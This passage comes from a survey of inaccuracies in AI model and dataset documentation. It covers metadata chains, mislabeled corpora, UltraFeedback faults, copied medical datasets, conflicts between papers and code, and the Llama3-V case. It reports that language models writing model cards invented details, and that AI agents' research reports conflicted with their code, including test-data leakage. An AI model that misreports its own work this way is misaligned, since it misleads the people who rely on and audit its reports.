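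Independence is more plausible when different people wrote the cards, which was usually the case. In more than four-fifths of the chains, the owner of the last model owned none of the others. But one chain contained 39 models from a single owner, who probably produced the cards with the same script. If so, the cards are likely to be right or wrong together, and the 2% figure is much too pessimistic.

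A chain with an error may still be good enough for some purposes. If the card for Heron-Mail gives Heron-7B as the base and omits the Instruct version in between, a reader will still trace the model to the right family and original developer. But they will miss the data used to train the Instruct version, which could be what they wanted to check.

### Finding the base model in the card's text

All the studies above relied on structured fields. Ajibode and colleagues ignored the free text of model cards because many cards mention other models only for comparison, but a test published in November 2026 suggests that the text is more useful than their choice implies.

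Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, examined HuggingBench, a set of tests built from a December 2024 copy of Hugging Face's data. In one test, a program must identify the base model of a derivative. The released cards omit the metadata header, which may name the base model, but keep the text below it.

Podstawski wrote a simple program that lists every model identifier in a card's text in order of appearance. In 2,055 test cases, 94% of them fine-tunes, the list included the correct base model 54.3% of the time and began with it 54.2% of the time. When the text contained the correct identifier, it therefore nearly always came first. One likely reason is that automatically generated cards begin with "This model is a fine-tuned version of", followed by the base model's name.

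The program did surprisingly well compared with the best method the benchmark's creators had reported, a trained one that learns from the pattern of links between models and does not read cards. When Podstawski reran that method, it ranked the right base model first in 44% of cases.

Podstawski's 54.3% is the share of cards whose text gives the same base model as the hub's record. That record comes from the uploader's own header, so the figure measures agreement between two parts of a card rather than accuracy, and it is open to the same objection as the match between card and configuration file. The other 45.7% cannot be counted as false, because their text may omit the base model or give only an informal name such as "Mistral 7B", which a search for full identifiers would miss.

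Podstawski also found a serious error in HuggingBench's files for a separate test of recommending models and other resources to users. One set of files recorded which items users had liked, and four other sets held facts about those items. Programs matched likes to facts by item number, but three of the four sets of facts numbered the items differently. For example, the model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct was number 17166 in the list of likes but 366541 in one set of facts, where number 17166 was an unrelated web application. A program would therefore attach a fact about that application to the model.

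In two of the sets, none of the 25,080 items received a correct fact. The benchmark's creators introduced this error when they exported their files. It did not affect the 54.3% figure, which comes from the model cards' text.

The faulty files had passed 34 format checks, including checks that every number was within the permitted range. Podstawski found the error by matching the items by name, which takes seconds. This supports the recommendation by Stalnaker and colleagues to store both a readable name and an internal identifier. The identifier stays the same when an owner renames a model, and the name lets a person or a script notice when an identifier points to the wrong item.

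## Datasets whose labels or contents were wrong

A model card can name the right training dataset and still mislead readers if the dataset's own label or card is wrong. Suppose the card for an imaginary model, Heron-Mail, says it was trained on Spanish emails from the dataset support-mail-es, but a third of those emails are in Portuguese. The card's writer may never discover the error. An auditor would have to read the emails to find it, because the card would match the configuration file and the training code.

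### Web text in the wrong language

Developers who collect web text in hundreds of languages cannot read it all, so they use a program called a language classifier to label the language of each text. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked such labels by hand in five public datasets. They sampled up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair. Fifty-one volunteers, who knew about 70 languages between them, marked whether each line was usable, in the wrong language or not language at all. In the translation datasets, they also marked wrong translations.

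Fifteen of the 205 samples contained no correct sentences, and in 87, fewer than half the sentences were correct. In mC4, the dataset Google used to train its language model mT5, much of the "Hawaiian" text was Twi, a language of Ghana, and much of the "Shona" was Kinyarwanda. The classifier that labeled the text by language could assign only the languages it was trained on, so text in any other language could be labeled as a similar-looking one.

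In a sixth dataset, JW300, 48 of the 417 language codes stood for sign languages, but the text under them was mostly English or Spanish. The "Zambian Sign Language" part paired English sentences with copies of themselves. This probably happened because the original web pages had videos with sign-language interpretation.

Averages weighted by language size had hidden these problems. Across the audited languages, 72% of mC4's sentences were correct when each language counted equally, but 93% were correct when languages were weighted by size. Eight large languages supply over 63% of mC4, and their text is nearly perfect. The developers had tested their datasets mainly on large languages like these.

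Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included the smallest corpora, so the count of 87 bad corpora does not describe a typical language. Some raters did not know the language and used dictionaries and web searches. In a check on one of the translation datasets, such raters agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a sentence was usable.

A card for mT5 that lists mC4 as training data is accurate, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model learned Hawaiian from a large body of Hawaiian text. Kreutzer and colleagues compared data quality with translation scores for another model, M2M124, which was trained on two of the datasets they audited and similar material. Across 21 languages, scores were higher where more of the sampled sentences were correct (rank correlation 0.44). Scores correlated more strongly with the amount of data (0.66), and most strongly with the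 estimated number of correct sentences, which combines the two measures (0.73). With only 21 languages, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 could easily be due to chance.

A finished dataset is hard to repair by running a better classifier over it. In a test on the worst translation corpora, this raised the median share of text in the right languages from 13.8% to 43.9% but also discarded most of the good sentences.

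Some later developers audited their data before release. For *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages. They dropped 79 languages and corrected the language labels on five datasets. In 141 languages they found large amounts of Bible text. Those labels were right, but a model that learns a language mainly from scripture may do badly on everyday text.

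Speakers of 23 languages each inspected between 50 and 1,000 documents from *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large collection of web text. The paper reports few wrong labels, except that the "Bosnian" text was mostly Serbian and the "Asturian" text was often Spanish. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) points to the same confusion between Bosnian and Serbian in large multilingual corpora, where the Bosnian part can be much bigger than the Serbian part even though Serbian has more speakers.

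Small languages remain in much worse shape. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, repeated the 2021 method for Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, with a native speaker as the rater:

| Corpus | Stated size | Usable share of 100 examples | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (with English) | 8.7 million pairs | 1% | Noise |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1.6 million | 12% | Other languages, such as Romansh and Piedmontese |
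| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | Repetitive Wikipedia entries written by bots |
| OLDI Seed (with English) | 6,193 pairs | 99% | None of note |

Lombard was very probably not among the 23 languages that speakers inspected for *HPLT 3.0*, because they would have noticed a corpus this poor. The CulturaX sample was entirely in Lombard, so it would have passed a check of the language label alone. People curated OLDI Seed by hand, and it probably contains more usable Lombard than its size suggests when compared with the millions of scraped lines.

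These percentages are rough. In WikiMatrix, an older translation dataset, Signoroni and Rychlý found 25% of the Lombard–English pairs usable, compared with 12% in the 2021 audit. Both estimates come from small samples and partly depend on the rater, but at either rate the data would need cleaning before use.

Classifiers still assign most labels in datasets this large. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports that FineWeb2, a web dataset in over a thousand languages, is labeled by a classifier with a separate confidence threshold for each language.

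A language tag on a dataset card can be valid and still name the wrong language. *QQ* (2026), which describes a toolkit for language metadata, reports that 119,583 of the 1,051,735 datasets on Hugging Face had a language tag in June 2026. The toolkit could match 99% of the 8,237 different tags to a known language. But the web dataset OSCAR had labelled its Alemannic text "als", the standard code for Tosk Albanian, and that tag would also match a known language.

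### UltraFeedback and its versions

Wrong labels in preference data are harder to notice than a wrong language label, which anyone who knows the language can easily spot. Preference labels are judgments about quality, so a reader has to think about the answers to see that a label is wrong. A preference dataset contains prompts, each with several scored answers. Developers often "binarize" the dataset, reducing it to pairs of one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer. They then train a chat model to favor the chosen answers, commonly with direct preference optimization (DPO).

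UltraFeedback is one of the most widely used of these datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied its ratings. *UltraFeedback* (2023) assumes that a strong model can stand in for human judges, and lists this assumption as a limitation. GPT-4 rated each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and also wrote a critique with an overall score. Hugging Face's H4 team trained its chat model Zephyr-7B-beta on pairs of answers chosen by the overall score.

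Argilla, a company that makes software for inspecting datasets, found the bug in UltraFeedback by sorting the chosen answers by score and reading those at the top. Some were plainly bad, and GPT-4's critiques of them were highly negative even though their overall score was 10, the maximum. Argilla first identified hundreds of such cases, reported the bug to UltraFeedback's makers and to Hugging Face, and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

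Argilla made new pairs from the average of the four separate ratings without waiting for a corrected original, and the chosen answer changed for about half the prompts. Most of these changes must come from the new rule for picking a winner, because UltraFeedback has tens of thousands of prompts and only 2,000 faulty examples. The changes therefore don't mean that half the original labels were wrong.

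On December 1, 2023, Argilla released Notus-7B-v1, a model that it trained on the new pairs with Zephyr's recipe. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the preference dataset is the only difference between the two models, which makes them a fairly clean test of the correction:

| Test | Zephyr-7B-beta | Notus-7B-v1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (share of comparisons won) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
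| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| TruthfulQA (one of the seven) | 57.45 | 54.37 |

The scores barely changed, although the models were trained on different choices for half the prompts. Perhaps the choices were often between answers of similar quality. The first two tests are also weak evidence here, because GPT-4 rated both the test answers and the training data.

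Another problem with the TruthfulQA scores is that UltraFeedback contains some of the test's questions, which check whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, noticed the overlap. Nathan Lambert, who worked there on the chat model Tülu 2, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that Tülu 2 and Zephyr-7B-beta had both trained on test questions and had scored among the best on this test.

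UltraFeedback's makers searched the dataset for 13-word runs shared with three other test sets, removed 48 matches, and advised users to check any further tests themselves. They made no false claim about contamination, but a hurried reader could remember only that they had "decontaminated" the dataset.

Lambert, posting as natolambert, also reported the contamination to the organizers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, in a discussion titled *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. The organizers asked for a list of affected models, with sources, and closed the discussion for inactivity after nobody posted one. Compiling such a list depends on model cards that name the training data, and their datasets field is often empty.

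At least five versions of UltraFeedback have appeared on the hub:

| Version | Scoring fault | TruthfulQA questions | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| openbmb/UltraFeedback | Present when Argilla examined it | Present in 2023 | Source for the versions below |
| HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized | Present when Argilla examined it | Present in 2023 | Zephyr-7B-beta, StableLM Zephyr 3B |
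| argilla/ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences | Avoided by using other ratings | Present when Argilla trained Notus | Notus-7B-v1 |
| allenai/ultrafeedback_binarized_cleaned | Unclear from the name | Reportedly removed | |
| argilla/ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences-cleaned | Probably avoided | Reportedly removed | |

Users can't tell from the word "cleaned" in a dataset's name which fault its makers removed. Judging by its name, the Allen Institute's version seems to start from Hugging Face's pairs, so it could lack the test questions and still contain the bad scores.

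People also refer to the same training data by different names. Lambert's report linked to the original dataset as the one behind Zephyr, whereas Argilla distinguished the original from Zephyr's binarized pairs. Both versions contain the TruthfulQA questions, so the distinction hardly affects that problem. But it is very important to someone who wants to know which answers a model learned to prefer, because two developers could each truthfully write "trained on UltraFeedback" after rewarding different answers to half the prompts.

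When a model card names its dataset precisely, other people can at least trace a known fault. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a question on the page for StableLM Zephyr 3B, YodelJudo reasoned that the model must share the problem unless its developers had filtered the data first, because they had used Hugging Face's binarized version. The Notus card not only names the exact version but also describes the scoring fault and warns that the TruthfulQA result is probably inaccurate. The model was still trained on test questions, but readers of the card know to ignore that score.

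The remaining labels would still be uncertain after the known faults were repaired. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the answers in five preference datasets with a separate reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, the model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Not all the other labels are wrong, because the reward model also makes mistakes and some pairs are nearly identical. But when the researchers used these scores and other quality ratings to select from all five datasets, the resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key tests.

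Some pairs may have no correct label. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that the binarized version of the dataset reduces four ratings to one label, which has to favor either helpfulness or safety when the two conflict. Users can't tell which one it favors from a model card that only names the dataset.

### Copies of medical images

The main problem with medical image datasets is that people copy a sound dataset and leave out the information that made it usable. In *Copycats* (2024), Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues searched Hugging Face and Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets and running machine-learning competitions, for copies of well-known collections. They looked most closely at ISIC, an archive of skin photographs that researchers use to train programs to recognize melanoma.

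A May 2024 search found 640 datasets related to ISIC on Kaggle and 27 on Hugging Face. The originals take up 38 gigabytes, while the Kaggle versions took up 2.35 terabytes, about 62 times as much. Some uploaders had added useful material, such as lesion outlines, but several popular versions, with around 13,000 downloads, omitted the original source or the licence.

The team found 350 Kaggle datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain-tumor scans, and 24 related to INBreast, a collection of mammograms. One INBreast uploader said, in effect, that the copy was a backup. A dataset called "ACDC lung" contained pictures of hearts. The uploader had probably confused ACDC, a set of cardiac scans, with ACDC-LungHP, which contains images of lung tissue. One copy of the skin dataset PAD-UFES-20 contained images from ISIC, another skin dataset. A model card that named either of these mislabeled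 uploads would misdescribe the training data.

Missing patient identifiers can inflate test results in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose a dataset has two photographs of each of 1,000 patients, and a developer randomly sets aside 400 of the 2,000 photographs for testing. For about 80% of the test photographs, the other photograph of the same patient will be in the training set. The model can then score well partly by recognizing patients, and the test result on its card will be correctly calculated but too high as an estimate of performance on new patients. Patient identifiers would have allowed the developer to keep each patient's photographs in the same set.

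Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues reviewed ten popular medical datasets and found a clear patient identifier for each case in only six of the originals. To check whether a copy has kept the identifiers, a user often has to download the whole dataset and open the files.

Kaggle gives datasets a usability score and labels those with high scores "well-documented", but the score goes up when fields are filled in, whatever they contain. Some datasets that scored 100% still had problems, and a provenance entry could be as vague as "uses internet sources".

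*Multi-Modal Graph Neural Networks for Colposcopy Data Classification and Visualization*, a study of images from cervical examinations, used a Kaggle dataset whose uploader had given no licence, and disclosed this in its data availability statement.

*Copycats* counted copies mainly by searching for names, so it would miss scans republished under a new name. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared the images instead. It gathered 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets, shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points, and recorded whether each point was brighter or darker than the scan's median. This turns each scan into 4,096 ones and zeros, and two scans count as duplicates if at most 100 of these digits differ.

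The method, combined with manual tracing and adjustments for particular datasets, found 118,487 duplicate pairs. Removing the extra copies would shrink the collection by 7.2%, to 524,250 scans. But the overlap was widespread. After the researchers grouped 782 small brain-imaging datasets from one repository into a single dataset, 136 of the remaining 253 shared at least one scan with another.

These counts are probably too low. The researchers checked 1,000 pairs that the method had flagged and confirmed 989 as duplicates, but they also found 974 duplicates among 4,000 close matches it had not flagged. Many of these were different reconstructions of the same scan. The method can also miss duplicates when a scan has been cropped or rotated.

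Overlaps between datasets can make a model card misleading even when every line is accurate. FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas, for example, both include scans from a third collection, AutoPET. If a developer trains a model on FLARE23 and tests it on DAP-Atlas, the card can correctly name both, and readers will take the score as evidence that the model works on new patients. Unless the developer removed the shared scans, some of the test patients were also in the training data. Overlaps are even harder to spot when the same scans have two names. The LiTS liver scans also circulate as part of another collection, under the name MSD03.

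### When the name does not fix a version

Datasets also change while their names stay the same. Suppose the owner of support-mail-es removes the Portuguese emails in June. The card for Heron-Mail, trained in March, still links to support-mail-es. A visitor who follows the link in July finds clean Spanish data and reasonably concludes that the model was trained on it, so the correction has made the card more misleading.

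The internal identifiers that Stalnaker and colleagues recommend would not show which version of a dataset a developer used, because they only distinguish one dataset from another. Hugging Face keeps a history of each dataset's files, so a developer could record the exact version, but the datasets field in a card's header usually contains only a name.

Dataset files can also contain less than their descriptions say. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) checked papers and dataset cards against the downloadable files. One dataset had far fewer items in the language under study than its paper described, because its makers had not uploaded some components. The researchers had also recorded another dataset as covering Hausa, based on a plausible secondary description, until the repository's language list showed that it did not.

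Sometimes the card is true but readers expect too much from it. Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of invented Korean people, draws on official statistics. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) argues that a card that names such statistics should also state which combinations of traits the dataset's makers checked. For example, a dataset could have the right shares of 20-year-olds and widowers but far too many 20-year-old widowers.

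Two main proposals would record more of this history. Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) presents an online review that links medical datasets to later research about them, so that users can find faults discovered after release. Kirchhoff and colleagues offer a short machine-readable form for dataset makers to list sources, known overlaps and any duplicates they removed. The makers fill in this form themselves, so it could be as wrong as a card. The team's website also lets them compare their own scans with about 526,000 stored fingerprints, which can reveal overlaps they did not know about.

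*Copycats* recommends permanent identifiers, such as the DOIs that journals give to articles. These keep a dataset findable but don't ensure that its record is accurate. For example, a library record with its own DOI credits *Ultrafeedback* to Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), who did not create the dataset, and lists Hugging Face's binarized version as the dataset's homepage.

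## Descriptions of architecture and training that conflict with code and files

Claims about a model's design are easier to check than claims about its data, because the configuration file records much of the design. But a repository may hold several descriptions of one model, written by different people at different times, and these descriptions sometimes conflict.

### Errors in cards that a language model wrote

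Toma, Grewal and Bezemer came across such disagreements while testing MCGenie, a program they built for *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. MCGenie uses a language model to write a model card from a repository's files. The researchers chose 48 popular models, at most one per organization, whose existing cards were in English and had at least 1,000 words. They removed those cards and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining readable files, plus the research paper for the 26 models that had one. Gemini had to cite a file for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain the answer.

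Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked each section against the files it cited, and OpenAI's GPT-5 settled their disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 each had one to three faulty sections out of about 34.

| Kind of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The statement differs from the cited file | 60% | A wrong dataset size for the model bge-m3 |
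| No file supports the statement | 23% | A claim about llama-2-ko-7b's language, inferred from its name |
| The citation is bad | 17% | A paper cited for a number that it does not contain |

These shares are based on only about two dozen errors, since two cases make up 8.5%. The researchers sorted the errors by hand but did not check whether the judges were right, and Gemini was judging its own output. In two cases the judges marked a source as missing only because the researchers had cut or removed files that were too awkward to process.

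The judges probably missed some errors too. The same study tested a simpler program, MCTidy, which only rearranges an existing card under standard headings. People checked its output against a list of every fact in the original card and found invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 sections (about 10%). The judges faulted only about 2% of MCGenie's sections, although writing a card is harder than rearranging one. MCTidy ran on an older Gemini model, which may explain part of the gap.

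These errors are all in generated cards, so they cannot show how accurate human-written cards are. Conflicts between a model's own sources are more relevant. The study mentions at least three such conflicts and names two of the models involved, Whisper large-v3 and BLOOM. The researchers weren't looking for conflicts, so there could easily be more among the 48.

### Whisper's frequency bands

OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3 takes audio converted into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that records how much sound falls in each frequency band at each moment. The configuration file sets 128 bands, but MCGenie's card gave 80 and cited the Whisper paper.

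The paper is right about the models it covers, but it came out in December 2022, before OpenAI increased the number of bands from 80 to 128 in large-v3. Hugging Face's *whisper-large-v3* card lists this change and a new token for Cantonese as the two differences from the previous large models. An early version of the card, which Hugging Face staff partly wrote and partly copied from the original model card, also gives 128.

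So by removing the card, the researchers had removed the only sentence that reconciled the paper with the configuration file. Others have made the same mistake with the card available. A product page from Mixpeek, which sells software for searching media files, gives 80 channels for large-v3. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *openai whisper large v3*, gives the correct 128. Although ChatGPT wrote the entry's summary, the figure is presumably correct because ChatGPT was summarizing the card.

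A user would soon notice the wrong number of bands, because the model's first layer expects 128 and the software reports an error if it receives 80. The same paper could also mislead people about the training data without causing an error, because it describes the data for the original models. According to the card, OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of weakly labeled audio and 4 million hours of audio that an earlier model, Whisper large-v2, had labeled.

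Even the card is a little misleading here. A 2024 copy first describes the training data as more than 5 million hours of "labeled data" and states only later that a model produced about four-fifths of the labels. The first description is defensible if machine-made labels count, but a reader who stops there could easily assume that people had transcribed the audio.

### BLOOM's vocabulary

BLOOM is a multilingual language model from the BigScience research collaboration. Its configuration file lists a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens (words and pieces of words), but its paper lists 250,680. MCGenie's card used the larger number and cited both sources, so the judges marked its citation of the paper as wrong.

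Padding is a likely explanation. A language model stores a table with a row of numbers for each token, and developers often add unused rows so that the table divides evenly among several processors. If BigScience wanted each of four processors to hold a multiple of 128 rows, the total number of rows had to be a multiple of 512. The next multiple of 512 above 250,680 is 512 × 490 = 250,880, the number in the configuration file. This doesn't prove that BigScience padded the table this way, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

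If the explanation is right, both numbers are correct, because the paper gives the number of tokens and the configuration file gives the number of rows. An audit script that only compared the two would wrongly report a false statement, as it would for Whisper if it treated the 2022 paper as a description of large-v3. An auditor therefore has to know what each field in a configuration file counts before relying on it.

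### Ratings by outsiders

Organizations that rate models on their openness can also get the facts about them wrong. In 2023 EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, alleged that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, contained serious factual errors. It published its own corrected scoring of BLOOM-Z, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, which came to 85%. EleutherAI is not neutral, since it also argued that the index was biased against openly released models like its own. Still, the dispute shows that such scoring is hard even for a model like BLOOM-Z, whose developer, BigScience, had published so much about its work.

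Some rating tools, such as the Model Openness Tool from the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data, score a model on which of its components are available and under what licences, not on whether its description is accurate. A model with a high score has material that users can check, such as training code, but the code may not match the description.

### Comparing a description with training code

When the researchers withheld the papers for the 26 models that had them, MCGenie could not identify a training dataset for 17 of those models, although it still had the other files. Training code is a much better source if the developer has published it.

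The card for Heron-Mail, the imaginary email model, might state that its developer trained it for three epochs (passes through the data) on 12,000 Spanish emails, and computed the loss, or training error, only on the replies. An auditor opens the training script and finds these lines:

```
parser.add_argument("--epochs", type=int, default=1)
emails = load_dataset("maria-r/support-mail-es", split="train[:5000]")
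batch["labels"] = batch["input_ids"]
```

The setting for epochs does not contradict the card, because one epoch is only the default and the developer could have typed `--epochs 3` when starting the run. The `load_dataset` line is more serious because it loads only the first 5,000 emails. If this script produced the model, the card's figure of 12,000 is wrong. The `labels` line trains the model to predict all the text, including the customer's email, so the card is also wrong about the loss.

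An auditor can make these checks without running any code, then run the script and compare the resulting score with the one on the card. Running the script would test the reported result, but it might not expose the error about the data. A model trained on 5,000 emails may well reach the stated score, particularly if the developer measured that score after training on the same emails.

### Discrepancies between papers and code

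*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects discrepancies of this kind between research papers and their code. It counts a mismatch only if it meaningfully changes the method. It excludes ordinary bugs and default settings that users could change to the paper's value, like the number of epochs in Heron-Mail's script. It distinguishes code that does something different from the paper, code that omits a step in the paper, and code with an important component that the paper omits.

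The researchers drew on complaints that users had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and on 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper. A language model sorted through 10,636 GitHub posts concerning 1,890 repositories linked to papers, and the researchers checked the posts it selected. After a final check, 42 discrepancies remained from the GitHub posts and 50 from the reports.

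GitHub posts identified about 2 discrepancies per 100 repositories, while reproduction reports identified about 29 per 100 reports. The two groups of papers differ, and the sorting of GitHub posts may have missed some complaints, but much of the gap probably arises because people who reproduce a paper read its code closely. Most users do not, so a lack of complaints about a repository is weak evidence that its documentation is accurate.

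In 55% of the 92 cases, the code did something different from the paper. About a quarter concerned the core algorithm and another quarter the loss. For example, one paper described scaling and shifting a layer's values by two learned numbers, but the code first squeezed both numbers into the range from 0 to 1. These discrepancies aren't necessarily dishonest. The person who wrote the paper may not have written the code, or a developer may have changed the code after the paper was finished. Some of the repositories were other people's reimplementations, so their errors aren't evidence about the code the paper's own team used.

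Baumgärtner and Gurevych then gave 22 language models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. GPT-5 found 70.0% of another 543 discrepancies that the researchers had planted, but it had also written those. Stronger models have come out since and would probably find more.

The models missed many more discrepancies than they falsely reported. A closer study of 20 papers combined the discrepancies already in the dataset with valid new ones that three models had found, for a total of 129. GPT-5 found 51% of these, and 88% of the discrepancies it reported were real. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 41% and 95%. A discrepancy that such a model reports therefore deserves attention, but a report of no discrepancies is weak evidence that there are none.

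All the models were worst at detecting important details in the code that the paper had left out. This suggests that the same method would work less well on model cards, which leave out much more than papers do. The median paper in the dataset had about 14,200 tokens, many times the length of a typical card.

### Static checks followed by a test run

ReAgent, a program described in *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), checks the claims in a research report by reading the code and then running it. It turns each claim into a structured record of the dataset, settings, metric and result. It then reads the repository's README, configuration files and main scripts, finds the code that corresponds to each claim, and looks for contradictions. Finally, one AI agent plans test runs and another carries them out. The second agent may repair a file path or install missing software, but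 may not alter the method.

The researchers tested ReAgent on reports and code that AI agents had produced while trying to improve existing models. They excluded 92 of the 188 repositories, mostly because a dataset or weights file was unavailable. Three of the researchers checked the other 96 by hand, with language models suggesting possible problems, and found at least one conflict between report and code in 28. In ten repositories, the method in the code differed substantially from the one in the report. In seven, test data or answers had leaked into training or tuning. Four had settings that did not match the report, and none had a fabricated dataset.

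Before any test run, ReAgent flagged 23 of the 28 faulty repositories, but it also flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. It was right about 78% of the repositories overall. A program that called every repository sound would have been right about 71%, but it would have found none of the faulty ones. An older auditing method found all 28, but it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, which would save a human auditor almost no work.

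The test runs reproduced the reported results for 33 repositories, but in eight of those the code still conflicted with the report. In a different kind of failure, one report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could obtain only 30.66 because a file that should have held the model's weights contained a web page. ReAgent classed this result as "blocked" instead of "mismatched", since the report could still be true. The same distinction applies when testing a model card by rerunning the code.

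Both studies examined research papers and reports rather than model cards, so their rates would be a poor guide to how often model cards disagree with training code. *SciCoQA* consists of papers with known discrepancies, and the ReAgent test covers only machine-written reports from one system. Many cards on Hugging Face make few claims that code could contradict. The Trainer generates others, and their hyperparameters should nearly always match the code.

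### What language models leave out of cards

Developers who dislike writing documentation can now ask a language model to do it, so errors typical of language models, such as plausible but invented details, will probably become more common on the hub. When MCTidy rearranged existing cards, it often added intended users that the original had not mentioned, such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators." In eight of the 48 cards, it added a reason for the choice of training data that the developers had not given.

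Language models also leave things out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, tested ten models on 2,541 research papers, each linked to a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page for the same model or dataset. For each one they built a reference card from all three sources. The models under test saw only the paper. Other language models rated how faithful the new cards were to their sources, and the researchers counted how many of the fields in the reference card each model had filled. Some of the results for model cards were:

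| Model | Faithfulness (out of 5) | Reference fields filled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.50 | 79% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.97 | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.49 | 49% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.32 | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.08 | 18% |

The best model, Qwen3-30B, wrote mostly accurate text but left out 21% of the fields. Its ratings hardly changed when the researchers gave it the GitHub and Hugging Face pages as well as the papers, so they concluded that it was overlooking details in long documents.

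The very low shares for GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash may be misleading. All four commercial models filled a much smaller share of fields on model cards than on dataset cards, while all six open models did the reverse. A split this consistent could come from how the test parsed the models' output.

The reference cards also have a weakness, because language models wrote them. Three small models drafted each card and a larger one edited the drafts. Two human experts rated a sample of 100 and preferred the edited cards to the drafts, but they disagreed about how good the edited cards were, giving average ratings of about 4.4 and 3.7 out of 5. Qwen3-30B also selected the source passages for the reference cards, so it may have scored well partly because they contained the kind of details it tends to select.

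MCGenie, which was instructed to state when information was missing, named no training dataset for 17 of its 48 models. Only three of the original cards lacked one, because the developers knew what data they had used even if they had not recorded it in any other file. A generated card can therefore be free of errors and still less informative than a human-written one.

An invented reason for choosing a dataset is harder for readers to notice than a blank field. Machine-written cards also make audits harder to interpret, because a card generated from the configuration file and training script will usually match both, even if that script did not produce the uploaded weights.

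## Uploads whose stated origin was disproved or disputed

Few people check the origin of an ordinary upload, but a model that seems to beat much larger models attracts scrutiny. In 2024 and 2025, outsiders challenged developers' claims about three such models, Llama3-V, Reflection 70B and Pangu Pro MoE. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that each investigation happened only because someone had the skills and time to do it.

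A false statement about a model's origin may result from a mistake, an omission, or deception. Weights and code can disprove the statement, but they rarely show what the developer knew.

### Llama3-V

On May 29, 2024, Aksh Garg, Siddharth Sharma and Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, a model that handles both text and images. They said it cost under $500 to train and rivalled GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for reading images. Garg and Sharma were undergraduates at Stanford, and Aljadery studied at the University of Southern California. The model's name suggested that they had built it directly on Llama 3, Meta's open language model.

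Users soon found a closer match in MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest had also based on Llama 3. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the two models had very similar structure and code, with some variables renamed. They also had the same tokenizer, including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* reports that a GitHub user called pzc163 set out the similarities in a long thread.

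The Llama3-V team first replied that its work came before MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 and that it had reused only the tokenizer from an earlier MiniCPM model. But Java Tech Enthusiast reports in *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?* that the two MiniCPM models' tokenizers differ in size and content, and that Llama3-V's appeared to come from the newer model.

Two teams can train different weights with the same code, so shared code does not prove that anyone copied the weights. The best evidence about the weights came from a collection of ancient Chinese texts on bamboo strips. The Tsinghua team had spent months scanning the strips and labeling each character, and used the results to train MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and ModelBest's chief scientist, told Sun (2024), in *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model*, that the team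 had never published this data. Llama3-V could still read the characters, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

Java Tech Enthusiast reports that Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 gave identical answers for 87% of 1,000 test images of the strips. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 made 194, and both models erred on 182 of the images. If the errors had been independent, both would have erred on about 46 images (0.236 × 0.194 × 1,000).

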